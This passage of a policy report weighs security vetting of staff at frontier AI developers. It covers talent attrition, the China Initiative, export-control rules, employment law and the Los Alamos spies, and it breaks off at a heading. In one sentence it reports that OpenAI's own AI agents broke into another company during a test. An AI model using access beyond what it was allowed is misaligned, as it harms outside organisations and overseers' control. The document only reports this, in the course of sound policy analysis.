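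In 2020 and 2021, RAND surveyed 1,178 software engineers, who were defence contractor staff, Silicon Valley staff or computer science alumni. According to Executive Gov (2022), a news site about government business, at least a third of the engineers at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. But more than three-quarters of each group saw Russia and China as serious threats. CSET compared its own survey results with another survey's, and in both, most technology staff were willing to work on defence projects.

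Some staff at frontier developers have asked for tighter security. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". Other employees complained to the company's leaders and board, according to The Indian Express. Such employees might readily accept vetting, or even prefer an employer that required it.

How people act on an objection is a better guide to whether they would leave than what they say in surveys. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for software that picks out objects in images, and Aiken and colleagues record that several resigned. Those who resigned were a tiny fraction of those who signed, but Google then announced that it would not renew the contract, so most of the signers never had to choose between their principles and their jobs.

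Vetting would force everyone to choose. An employee who objected to Maven could sign the letter and keep working, but one who objects to vetting would have to fill in a long form or lose her access, and putting the form off indefinitely would amount to refusing. The Maven resignations therefore probably understate how many employees would refuse vetting, even though the stakes for conscience were higher with Maven.

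### People who would feel suspected

Suspicion can drive away people who have nothing to hide. The best evidence comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign launched in 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade-secret theft for China. Prosecutors accused several of the academics they charged of hiding Chinese posts or funding when dealing with American agencies, but not of spying. The department ended the campaign in 2022.

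*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022; final version in PNAS, 2023) measured the China Initiative's effect on scientists of Chinese descent. It used the affiliations on more than 2.3 million papers to find people with Chinese surnames who first published from the United States and later from abroad. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, from SCCEI, a Stanford centre on the Chinese economy, gives the published results. Between 2010 and 2021, 19,955 such scientists left. The yearly number rose from 900 to 2,621, and it rose by 75 per cent after the initiative began. About two-thirds of those who left in 2021 went to mainland China or Hong Kong, up from 48 per cent in 2010.

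Departures were already rising before 2018, so the initiative can't account for the whole increase. If the 75 per cent compares 2021 with 2018, about 1,500 scientists left in 2018, and departures grew by 6 or 7 per cent a year up to then and by about 20 per cent a year afterwards. At the old rate, about 1,800 would have left in 2021, so the faster growth accounts for roughly 800 of that year's 2,621 departures. The pandemic, attacks on Asian Americans and China's increased spending on science came in the same years, so the initiative caused fewer than 800 of the departures, perhaps far fewer. The method also misses company researchers who don't publish.

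Xie and his colleagues also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 per cent had considered leaving the country. Yet 89 per cent said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. Those who felt unsafe cited fear of government investigations (67 per cent) only slightly more often than anti-Asian hate and violence (65 per cent). People with strong feelings on the subject were probably more likely to answer the online survey.

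The survey's findings on paperwork are the most relevant to vetting. Among scientists with federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. Of the 445 people who planned to avoid grants, 84 per cent feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures, and 65 per cent worried that their work with Chinese colleagues would put them under suspicion. The government's clearance questionnaire is longer and more personal than a grant form. A false answer on it can be a crime only if it is deliberate, but a scientist who has watched colleagues go on trial may not trust a prosecutor to tell a lie from a mistake. A company's own form would be less frightening, since it usually carries no risk of prosecution.

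The China Initiative is only partly comparable to vetting at AI companies. It consisted of prosecutions, mostly of people with ties to China. Under a vetting policy, everybody would know in advance what they would be asked, although people with relatives in China would still get more of the questions. Academics also need federal grants, which researchers at Anthropic or OpenAI don't.

Some scientists who felt under suspicion stayed but got less done. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, investigated many of its grant holders over undeclared ties to China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* combines publication data with interviews of 12 scientists, most of them senior and about half of Chinese heritage. Scholars who had worked with China before the investigations later published less in the life sciences, and their papers had less influence.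 Two interviewees had lost their funding for several years, and most were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. A company's resignation figures would not include this kind of loss.

#### The two Yao Shunyus

The best-known researcher to leave a frontier developer over China is Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind. According to Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics)* (2026), he worked at Anthropic from October 2024 to September 2025, joined Google DeepMind on 29 September 2025, and cited Anthropic's anti-China stance as a reason for leaving. His own website confirms the move and lists his work on reinforcement learning for Claude 3.7 and the Claude 4 family, but gives no reason for leaving.

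Another researcher called Yao Shunyu worked at OpenAI and then became chief AI scientist at Tencent, the Chinese technology company. Confusing the two would wrongly suggest that a researcher left Anthropic in protest for a Chinese company. Anthropic's Yao went to another American-owned developer.

His case is weak evidence about vetting because he reportedly complained about the company's public position on China, not about any questions it had asked him about his family or money. He also moved to a company that had reportedly begun to screen its staff more closely in 2024, so he can't have been looking for an employer that ignored Chinese spying. The case shows that a researcher with good offers may leave over how his employer talks about his country, so how a company explains vetting to its Chinese staff could matter as much as the form.

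### People who would never apply

The United States attracts far more AI researchers than any other country, so it could lose many future applicants. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) reports an autumn 2019 survey of 524 researchers with papers at two leading AI conferences, 17 per cent of those contacted. Among respondents living outside the United States, 58 per cent put their chance of moving there within three years above one in four. Britain came second with 35 per cent and Canada third with 28 per cent.

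When asked what shapes such decisions, 91 per cent of respondents chose professional opportunities. Most also chose lifestyle and culture, the political climate and personal relations, and almost half chose ease of immigration. These answers suggest that researchers will put up with considerable bureaucracy for a better job, and they already do. Of the respondents living in the United States, 69 per cent called visa and immigration problems a serious obstacle to good research there.

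CSET's survey of recent graduates from top American AI doctoral programmes, *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020), points the same way. Among graduates who chose to leave the country, 58 per cent rated job opportunities elsewhere as highly relevant to their decision, 57 per cent rated family and friends that way, and a third the American immigration system.

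Newer evidence concerns immigration rules, and no one has yet asked about vetting. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed to cap student visas at four years, less time than most doctorates take. Kraus cites a survey of international students in which 18 per cent of those who planned to finish a doctorate and stay would "definitely" not have come under such a rule, and another 31 per cent "probably" would not have. But people who tell a survey that they would stay away often come anyway, and Kraus notes that early government data suggested a milder fall in foreign enrolment that year than the large one some observers had expected.

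Fewer of China's best students now apply to study in America. A Tsinghua University official said that about 20 per cent of its engineering graduates apply for American doctorates, down from 50 per cent before the pandemic, according to VietNamNet's *Lý do các nhà khoa học AI hàng đầu ồ ạt rời*, a Vietnamese summary of a Financial Times report. Steve Hsu, a professor at Michigan State University, attributes the drop to American immigration policy and better jobs in China. If intelligence-grade vetting became normal at American developers, it would give these students another reason to stay in China, but the group it could deter has already shrunk.

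Between 2022 and 2025, the share of top AI researchers who worked in China rose from 27.1 to 40.6 per cent, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 per cent, according to a Carnegie count of conference authors reported in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The article attributes the change to more Chinese researchers choosing to stay and work in China. The samples for the two years differ greatly in size, and the American share can fall without anyone leaving the United States if the number of researchers in China grows faster.

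### Where people go when they leave

Researchers at frontier developers change employers often, and mostly for a direct competitor. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60 per cent went to three rivals, with 25 per cent going to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

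Zeki also compares how many people each company hires with how many it loses. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for every one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in mid-2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. These ratios flatter companies that are growing fast, but combining them with growth gives a rough rate of departure:

people who leave in a year ÷ staff at the start of the year = growth rate ÷ (hires per leaver − 1).

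Zeki puts annual growth in research and engineering staff at 152 per cent for Anthropic and 97 per cent for OpenAI. The formula then gives departures of about 7 per cent of the starting staff at Anthropic and 21 per cent at OpenAI. The rates fall to about 4 and 14 per cent when departures are divided by the average number of staff during the year, which is much larger. These figures are rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022, while the ratios cover only 2025. Anthropic's rate is also low partly because many of its staff are new, and few people leave a job in their first months.

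DeepMind's publication rules are close to a test of what happens when one company adopts a security measure alone. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers and a tougher internal review, to stop competitors from benefiting. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the fall in DeepMind's hiring coincided with the tighter rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made the company less attractive to scientists.

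Current and former staff blamed the departures not only on the rules but also on cash offers from rivals, shares in companies that had not yet gone public, poor morale, and the shift from open-ended science to improving Google's products. Many of those who left went to Anthropic and OpenAI, which also keep the details of their best models secret, so a wish to publish freely can't have been everyone's main motive. But some of the others founded their own companies. A researcher who resents vetting could do the same, and a start-up with thirty employees would probably be too small for any vetting rule to cover.

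#### Going to China

Chinese companies are recruiting hard. Allen Sun, a headhunter in Beijing, flew to California when Meta announced in April that it would lay off 10 per cent of its staff, according to Mint's *China’s best and brightest tech talent is going back to China*. Some of his clients let him match or exceed Silicon Valley pay. Wu Yonghui, a former vice-president at Google who helped develop its Gemini models, now heads research at the AI arm of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

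The numbers still look small. Three AI headhunting firms told the Financial Times that they had moved more than 30 researchers from the United States to China in 12 months, up from a handful the year before. Thirty is about one in 700 of the people Zeki tracks. That count leaves out researchers who go home without a headhunter, and even a few departures can matter a great deal, as Wu's presumably does to ByteDance. The number of recent graduates returning to China to look for work rose by 12 per cent in 2025, according to a Chinese recruitment site cited by Mint, but most of them will never have worked at a frontier developer.

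The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes a new Chinese visa for scientists and generous research grants. It reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, one person had moved in the opposite direction. The ratio seems to compare Chinese people in the United States with foreigners in China. If so, China finds it hard to attract researchers from countries such as Germany or India who object to American vetting, but the ratio doesn't show how many Chinese researchers go home.

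Surveys have made the risk look larger than it turned out to be. In the 2019 survey by Zwetsloot and colleagues, 53 per cent of respondents with a first degree from China put their chance of moving there within three years above one in four. But of the 100 researchers with such degrees whom Sheehan and Zhuang traced, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025, even though those six years included most of the China Initiative and the pandemic. The survey covered different people, some of whom lived outside the United States.

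### Two companies and a vetting rule

The competitive argument against vetting is that a company that vets its staff loses some of them to rivals that don't. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to vet, with the following invented payoffs. Vetting saves a company 4 by preventing thefts and costs it 1 in delays and administration. If only one company vets, staff worth 5 move to its rival. If both vet, each loses staff worth 1 to other employers.

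| | B vets | B doesn't vet |
|---|---|---|
| **A vets** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −2, B gets 5 |
| **A doesn't vet** | A gets 5, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Whatever B does, A does better by not vetting. If B doesn't vet, A gets 0 instead of −2, and if B does, A gets 5 instead of 2. B reasons in the same way, so neither vets and both get 0, although both would have got 2 if they had vetted together. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If *s* is the value of the thefts that vetting prevents, *c* its direct cost, *m* the value of the staff who move to a rival that doesn't vet, and *x* the value of the staff who leave when both companies vet, the dilemma arises when

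*x* < *s* − *c* < *m*.

A rule that binds both companies would prevent either from gaining researchers by vetting less than the other. The companies could try to agree on a standard themselves, and Anthropic promised the government in June to work towards a common security standard for the industry. But each company would have a reason to apply a voluntary standard loosely. An agreement not to hire each other's former staff would probably break competition law.

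A legal rule would not remove *x*, the loss from researchers leaving for employers the rule doesn't cover. A researcher could still go to a company abroad, such as the French developer Mistral AI, one of the main gainers as DeepMind's share of research hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa has fallen. She could also join a developer of open models, which publishes its weights for anyone to download. A rule meant to protect weights would have little to protect there, although the company may still have algorithmic insights it wants to keep secret. If *x* were 4 instead of 1, vetting together would leave both companies with −1, worse than if neither vetted. A binding rule therefore makes sense for the companies only if few researchers would leave in these ways. The figures on moves to China suggest that few do now, but researchers who leave today can go to an American rival, and a rule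 that bound all the rivals would make moving abroad more tempting.

Theft makes the game worse in ways the table leaves out. Much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on the country or on other developers, so a company that counts only its own losses will set *s* too low. And if A vets its staff but B doesn't, a foreign service can send its recruits to B and learn much of what it wanted to know about A's methods.

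Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that with competition so tense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even against America's greatest adversaries. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that some staff who raised concerns came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about their concerns. OpenAI disputes this and points to its spending on security.

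OpenAI's recent behaviour doesn't quite fit DePue's claim. In August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to a person familiar with the change, which must have slowed it somewhat. This came after OpenAI's own AI agents had broken into another company during a test and outside researchers had got into staff accounts, so his claim may still hold except in the months after a public failure. Strengthening computer systems also gives engineers no reason to leave, so a company might be willing to do that and still be afraid to vet its staff.

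### What holds people in place

The argument depends on *m*, the staff who would move to a rival because it doesn't vet. If *m* in the example were 2 instead of 5, a company that vetted alone would gain 1, so it could go ahead without waiting for others. A researcher who dislikes vetting leaves only if that dislike outweighs what she would give up by taking her next best job.

For many people the difference in pay between employers is large. Mint reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered pay packages of $100 million last year, and Kraus mentions one potentially worth more than $1 billion over six years. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI hold shares that could rise steeply when the companies go public, and those who leave early usually give up the shares they haven't yet earned. Vetting would therefore probably drive away fewer people before the companies go public than after,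 when staff can sell their shares and leave. The shares also attract people from other companies, and current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that the shares were a reason for departures.

Frontier research also needs enormous computing power, which few employers have. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for a university or a small start-up can no longer train the largest models. But rivals such as Google and Meta also have the computing power, so it ties researchers to the large developers as a group more than to any one of them. It makes *x* small but does little to reduce *m*.

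Mission is more specific to one employer. Anthropic has taken a harder public line on China than most of its rivals, yet it had by far the best ratio of hires to leavers in 2025 and hired more of DeepMind's leavers than any other company. In June it hired John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Fortune (2026) covered the departures on 23 June, while the government was still barring Anthropic's foreign staff from the company's newest models. The ban would not have applied to Jumper, who was born in Arkansas, and it evidently didn't deter him from joining. Yao's departure shows that Anthropic's public line on China can also lead someone to leave, and the figures don't measure how many Chinese researchers never applied.

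SpaceX is the usual example of a company that limits whom it hires and still gets the people it wants. American arms-export law covers its rockets, so it needs a licence to let a "foreign person" work on them. In practice it hires only people outside that legal category. The Justice Department once sued it for allegedly turning away refugees, whom the law doesn't count as foreign persons. SpaceX has more than 10,000 employees and regularly ranks near the top of surveys of where American engineering students want to work.

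The SpaceX example is better evidence for a rule that binds every developer than for one developer vetting alone. Every American rocket company has to obey the same law, so an engineer who dislikes the limits can't escape them by moving to another one. SpaceX also never had a large foreign workforce to lose, whereas about 24 per cent of research staff at a typical frontier developer would be foreign persons on the middle estimate. And the limit concerns only legal status, so a green card holder can work on a rocket engine at SpaceX without telling the company about her family's property abroad.

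## Can foreign researchers be vetted without being shut out?

Most foreign researchers can probably be vetted without being shut out, if reviewers look at each person's contacts and conduct instead of citizenship. A researcher on a visa could then do nearly all the work of building a frontier model. Chinese citizens would still have to stay out of a few jobs, because American export law almost entirely excludes them. The checks would also be weakest on a foreign researcher's life abroad, which worries officials most.

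SpaceX's limit depends only on legal status. Under a contacts test, an engineer on a visa would face the same questions as one with a green card. Just Security's July 2026 proposal is the most detailed version of such a test written for AI companies.

### A plan for who may see what

The proposal starts from the technology control plan, which sets out in writing which employees may access export-controlled technology and on what conditions. Defence contractors, chip makers and research universities have used such plans for decades to employ foreigners. A plan covers physical and computer security, staff screening, training, internal checks and a commitment from management.

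An AI company needs to account for export controls even if nobody there works on weapons, because its models can produce controlled information when asked. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test by the Law Reform Institute, which worked with an expert on the rules for military technology. The testers asked public models from four leading American developers plain questions, without trying to get round safeguards. Every model gave information in at least one category of weaponry that would probably count as controlled. The testers didn't build anything to check whether the answers were right, so the result shows only that a model can produce information the law restricts.

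The risk is greater inside a developer, because staff use models that are more capable than the public ones and may lack their safeguards. If a foreign employee gets controlled data from such a model, the company has made a deemed export and can owe civil penalties even if nobody intended the export. An ordinary control plan records who opened which file, but a model can produce information that was never in a file, so Just Security recommends that developers log what staff enter into internal models and what the models return.

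The checks then deepen with access:

| What the employee can do | What the company checks |
|---|---|
| Most jobs | Legal status, and government lists of restricted people |
| Query unreleased models, or test models for weapons or hacking skills | Contacts with countries of concern |
| Move raw weights, or switch off a model's safeguards | The clearance guidelines in SEAD 4, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting |

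The contributors expect most employees to stay in the first row. That is believable for a whole company, but less so for its researchers, many of whom presumably query unreleased models every day. Most researchers could easily belong in the second row.

### Contacts instead of passports

The test in the second row comes from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on military technology. A British aerospace firm that lawfully receives American technical data might employ an engineer from India or Lebanon. Until 2011 the firm in effect had to collect its workers' nationalities and birthplaces, which was burdensome and conflicted with foreign privacy and labour laws, according to Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011). The State Department then added section 126.18, which lets the firm either rely on a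 clearance from its own government or screen its employees and have them sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Under the US regulation *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* (eCFR, 2026), "nationality does not, in and of itself, prohibit access". A firm screens employees for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries, including regular travel there, recent or continuing contact with their agents or nationals, a home or salary there, business relationships, and continued allegiance. The firm must keep its screening records for five years and show them to American officials on request.

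An American AI company can copy this test but can't rely on it, because section 126.18 covers only foreign organisations and their staff abroad. The test is also harsher on Chinese employees than it first appears, because it presumes that anyone with substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries, including China, is a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise. Under a literal reading, a weekly call to a mother in Wuhan is a continuing contact with a Chinese national. The presumption would also apply to a Londoner with a business partner in Shenzhen, but few Londoners would be affected, while nearly every Chinese citizen would be because they have Chinese relatives. A developer would do better to use the test's list of relevant contacts without the presumption.

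Nationality still matters under the section. Staff who are nationals only of NATO or European Union countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland can get access under a separate exemption, with a non-disclosure agreement and without being asked about their contacts.

### Licences, and why Chinese citizens have the hardest time

Some work requires a licence even if the researcher passes vetting. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most technology with both civil and military uses but don't restrict hiring. According to the Bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, an employer needs a deemed-export licence to release controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States if sending it to that person's home country would require a licence.

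Each application covers one person. It contains a letter of explanation, a control plan and a résumé, which should include any military service, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024). Until officials decide, the employer must keep the person away from the controlled work. A 1995 executive order gives the agencies 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the president.

Few AI jobs need such a licence now. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the legal powers behind it remain. Commerce used them for the June order against Anthropic, then on 26 June exempted the company's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Officials let them all back in at once, apparently without checking anyone's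 contacts.

Where a licence is needed, Chinese citizens are worst placed under both the EAR and ITAR. Exceptions in the EAR let nationals of some partner countries see certain technology without a licence, but no comparable exception covers China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's policy is to approve deemed-export applications on three conditions, the first being that its licensing policy would allow the technology to go to the person's home country. Strict limits on exports to China therefore also restrict what a Chinese engineer in San Francisco can be shown. Under ITAR, the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

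The two sets of rules also determine nationality differently. The EAR use a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while ITAR count every citizenship the person has ever held. A researcher who was born in China and became a Canadian citizen is therefore Canadian under the EAR but both Canadian and Chinese under ITAR. Researchers with an American green card don't count as foreign under either.

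### Jun's first three years

Jun is a hypothetical 29-year-old researcher who grew up in Wuhu, in eastern China, and earned a bachelor's degree in Nanjing and a doctorate in Illinois. A frontier AI developer in San Francisco wants him to study how its models change during training.

The company must sponsor him for an H-1B visa and tell the immigration service whether his job will need an export licence, a duty described in Shipman & Goodwin's *New Guidance for Foreign Employee Export License Applications*. His manager thinks it won't. The company checks the government's lists of restricted people, doesn't find his name, and he starts work. Nobody asks about his parents until his job changes.

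Six months later his team begins to use an unreleased model, and a reviewer asks about his contacts. Jun calls his parents every week and flies home each Lunar New Year. They bought a small flat in his name. He is also finishing a paper with his old professor. Under the wording of section 126.18, nearly all of this counts as contact. But nobody in China pays him, the paper uses public data, and he earns the price of the flat in a few months. The reviewer approves him on the condition that he reports his trips, leaves his work laptop behind, and asks before starting any new project with the professor. A more cautious reviewer could refuse him on the same facts.

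In Jun's second year, a chip company shares confidential manufacturing data with the developer so that the model can learn to help the chip company's engineers. Sending the data to China would require an export licence, so the developer has to apply for one before Jun can see them. He works on something else while he waits. Whether the licence is granted depends more on US chip policy towards China than on his résumé.

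In Jun's third year, the company has to find out whether its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. This worry is now routine. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) report in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that between June and August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their models often surpassed human experts in biology. The testers try to get the most dangerous answers they can, and the company can't tell beforehand whether an answer will fall under the EAR, where a licence for Jun is at least possible, or under ITAR, where it isn't. The Just Security article concludes that a developer would probably have to keep people like Jun out of such tests, though not away from the model.

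Jun loses very little if he specialises in training methods. But if he tests models for biological risks, the rule bars him from working in his field at every American developer that follows it, and the company loses a tester it may badly need.

Some years later he gets his green card. Export law then stops treating him as a foreign person, so he can join the tests, although his parents still live in Wuhu and he still owns the flat. A contacts review could continue after that. This is the best argument for having one, since Alfozan, the engineer charged with bugging OpenAI, also had a green card.

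### What employment law allows

Section 1324b of the Immigration and Nationality Act forbids employers to reject citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most green card holders because of their citizenship status. It doesn't protect Jun while he is on a visa, so the company could have turned him down for needing one. Federal civil rights law would still have stopped it from rejecting him because his family is Chinese.

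Despite the ban on citizenship discrimination, an employer may discriminate where "a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires" it, according to the Justice Department, quoted in FOX 26 Houston's *Dept. of Justice wants to drop lawsuit against Elon Musk's SpaceX*. So if the government ordered developers to let only citizens near model weights, they could obey. A developer that adopted the same rule voluntarily would probably break the law if it turned away a green card holder. Voluntary vetting therefore has to be based on contacts and conduct rather than citizenship.

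The Justice Department's suit against SpaceX ended without a ruling on how far export law lets an employer limit hiring by immigration status. In August 2023 the department alleged that SpaceX had for years discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying, and had limited jobs to citizens and green card holders. It argued that SpaceX had no legal reason to exclude refugees and people with asylum, because they can see export-controlled information on the same terms as citizens. SpaceX sued in turn, arguing that the department's in-house judges were unconstitutional, and a federal court in Texas halted the department's case in November 2023, as JURIST's *US federal court blocks DOJ proceedings against SpaceX* (2023) reported. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants* (2025), the department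 asked in February 2025, under President Trump, to drop the case permanently, and it ended by early March. The statute hasn't changed, so a later administration could sue an AI company on the same grounds.

A contacts test also carries a legal risk. Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, bars rules that look neutral but fall mainly on people of one national origin, unless the employer can show that the job requires them. A contacts test that asks about relatives in China is such a rule. Title VII exempts security requirements that the government imposes under a statute or executive order, so here too a company following government orders is better protected than one acting on its own.

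California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act covers outside reports on a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living", which describes most of what a clearance investigator looks for. Its notice and consent rules apply to routine vetting, which is most of what a developer would do, but not to cases where the employer already suspects the person of wrongdoing. A company can avoid much of the act by using its own investigators instead of an agency, which may be a reason to build an internal team.

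Other laws would stop a company from copying the clearance system in full. A 1988 federal law bars most private employers from using polygraphs. Since 2024, California has barred most employers from penalising staff for off-duty cannabis use, except in jobs that need a federal background investigation or clearance. A clearance adjudicator can therefore count a researcher's cannabis use against her, but a company that applied the same guidelines could lose in court. The Just Security article suggests that Congress override the California report rules for a few defined AI jobs and keep them for everyone else.

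### What Washington has offered

If the government did the vetting, some of these problems would disappear. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, offers AI companies such help, but only as one of several things that partnerships "may include", alongside shared warnings about threats and joint security tests. The offer depends on Congress providing money and gives nobody a right to the help. The paragraph containing the offer doesn't mention the FBI, which leads the hunt for foreign spies inside the United States.

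The agencies had 120 days to set up the partnerships, until 3 October 2026. No agency seems to have announced a vetting partnership since, though one might well stay private. On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has until early February to recommend how the government should oversee AI. After its first meeting, Clayton told CNBC that commercial and state espionage were "realities". But Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* lists committees that deal with incident reports, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and describes none as covering staff.

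AI companies have hired people who used to vet staff for the government. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, and OpenAI has hired from the CIA, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic told the newspaper that it vets personnel strictly but gave no details. Former officers know how to question someone about relatives abroad, but they no longer have the files that would show whether a relative works for an intelligence service.

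If agencies started sending companies recommendations, someone would have to decide how to handle wrong ones. An applicant for a clearance gets the objections in writing and can ask for a hearing. An employee whose company received only a "no" from an agency, without reasons, would get neither, and her manager couldn't argue for her.

### Los Alamos

The usual precedent for trusting foreign scientists is Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Pole, worked there without taking British or American citizenship, and Niels Bohr, a Dane, came as an adviser. Enrico Fermi became an American in 1944, shortly before he moved there, but he was still an Italian citizen when he ran the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, in December 1942. The government had classed him as an enemy alien until that October.

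Los Alamos is a slightly weaker precedent for hiring foreign scientists than people suggest. Many of its famous émigrés, including Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and John von Neumann, were American citizens before the laboratory opened in 1943, so a citizenship rule would have let them in. It would have excluded Bohr, Rotblat and the British mission of about two dozen scientists, including Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union.

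Fuchs joined the German Communist Party in 1932 and fled to Britain the following year. He began passing secrets to Soviet intelligence in 1941 and became a British citizen in 1942. After moving to Los Alamos in 1944, he gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists closely modelled their first bomb, tested in 1949, on it. He confessed in 1950. Historians commonly estimate that atomic spies saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

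A test of contacts and conduct should have caught Fuchs, because his party membership was the kind of fact it looks for. MI5, the British security service, had known since 1934 of a report that he was a communist. But the report came from a German consulate, and MI5 gave little weight to what Nazi officials said about a refugee. The Americans then accepted Britain's assurance that it had vetted its team, without checking for themselves. A developer that relies on an agency's recommendation, or on an allied government's clearance as section 126.18 allows, could make the same mistake.

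A citizenship rule wouldn't have kept the bomb secret either. Two other spies at Los Alamos, the physicist Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass, were born in New York. Security officers worried about the communist friends and relatives of the project's American scientific director, Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, ordered a clearance for him anyway in 1943 because he thought Oppenheimer essential. Groves was right about him, but an AI company's managers will feel the same pressure to approve the people they need most, and they won't always be right.

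### The national laboratories and the chip makers

The American national laboratories still employ and host many foreigners, mostly on unclassified research. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, about 40,000 were given access in the 2023 fiscal year, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia. The Energy Department checks visitors from countries it considers sensitive against counterintelligence records, and a host at the laboratory is responsible for each visitor. The AI proposal would work quite similarly, but the laboratories have a large advantage because the government itself runs the checks.

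Congress evidently didn't think that was enough. A defence law passed in December 2024 bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories, including Los Alamos, unless the department grants a waiver. The ban applies no matter how well a person would do under questioning. A similar rule for citizens of enemy countries in 1942 would have kept Fermi off the Chicago reactor unless he got a waiver.

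Chip makers are a more encouraging case. In the 2001 fiscal year Commerce approved 822 deemed-export applications and rejected three, according to a 2002 GAO audit. Nearly three-quarters of the approvals were for people from countries of concern, who mostly worked with computer, electronics and telecommunications technology. When Commerce sharply tightened its controls on chip technology for China in October 2022, it left deemed exports out of the new rules, so Chinese engineers in American firms could keep working.

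These figures show that licensing can work on a large scale without emptying laboratories. But they are old and come from a time when relations between the United States and China were friendlier. Refusals are also low partly because employers rarely apply for people they expect officials to refuse. The figures don't show whether the licences stopped any spying. In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general warned, in a report that the Bureau of Industry and Security cites in later guidance, that the controls might not keep sensitive technology from foreigners in the country. A chip maker can list its controlled documents in advance, but an AI developer may not be able to, because its model could write new ones at any time.

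### What a reviewer in San Francisco can't see

Almost everything a reviewer would know about Jun's contacts comes from Jun. She can confirm his doctorate with a phone call, but she would get no more help in Wuhu than a government investigator gets in Novosibirsk. If she hired someone to ask questions in Wuhu, the authorities might hear of it. An honest applicant with an ordinary family therefore reports more worrying contacts than a trained spy does. The government might at least have intercepted messages or a defector's account to check the form against.

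A false identity defeats the test because the contacts the applicant declares belong to someone who doesn't exist. Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing, quoted by Constantin, that job seekers with false identities have targeted it and that it expects more of them. Fingerprints and checks with former colleagues are a better defence against false identities than questions about travel.

Software can search papers, grants and company records for ties that an applicant left out, and federal agencies have begun to use it. Sternstein (2026), in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*, reports that experts warn AI could misunderstand research partnerships and hide real espionage unless people make the final judgement. Software is best at finding public ties, such as joint papers, so it may miss a recruited spy, who has good reason to keep his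 dealings secret.

The filing also warns that state-backed actors could pressure staff after they join. A government can do this through their families, for instance by stopping a father from leaving the country or sending officials to visit a mother at home. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Jun may be entirely loyal to his employer and still be vulnerable to this pressure, and nothing he can truthfully say in an interview makes his parents safer. He could improve his score only by no longer calling them, which would leave them just as exposed.

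A company can do more about this after hiring than before. Jun might not report an approach to the security team if doing so would end his career, and the company would then lose its best chance of finding out. He would have a reason to come forward if he could keep his job and salary while the team moved him off sensitive work.

### When a check becomes profiling

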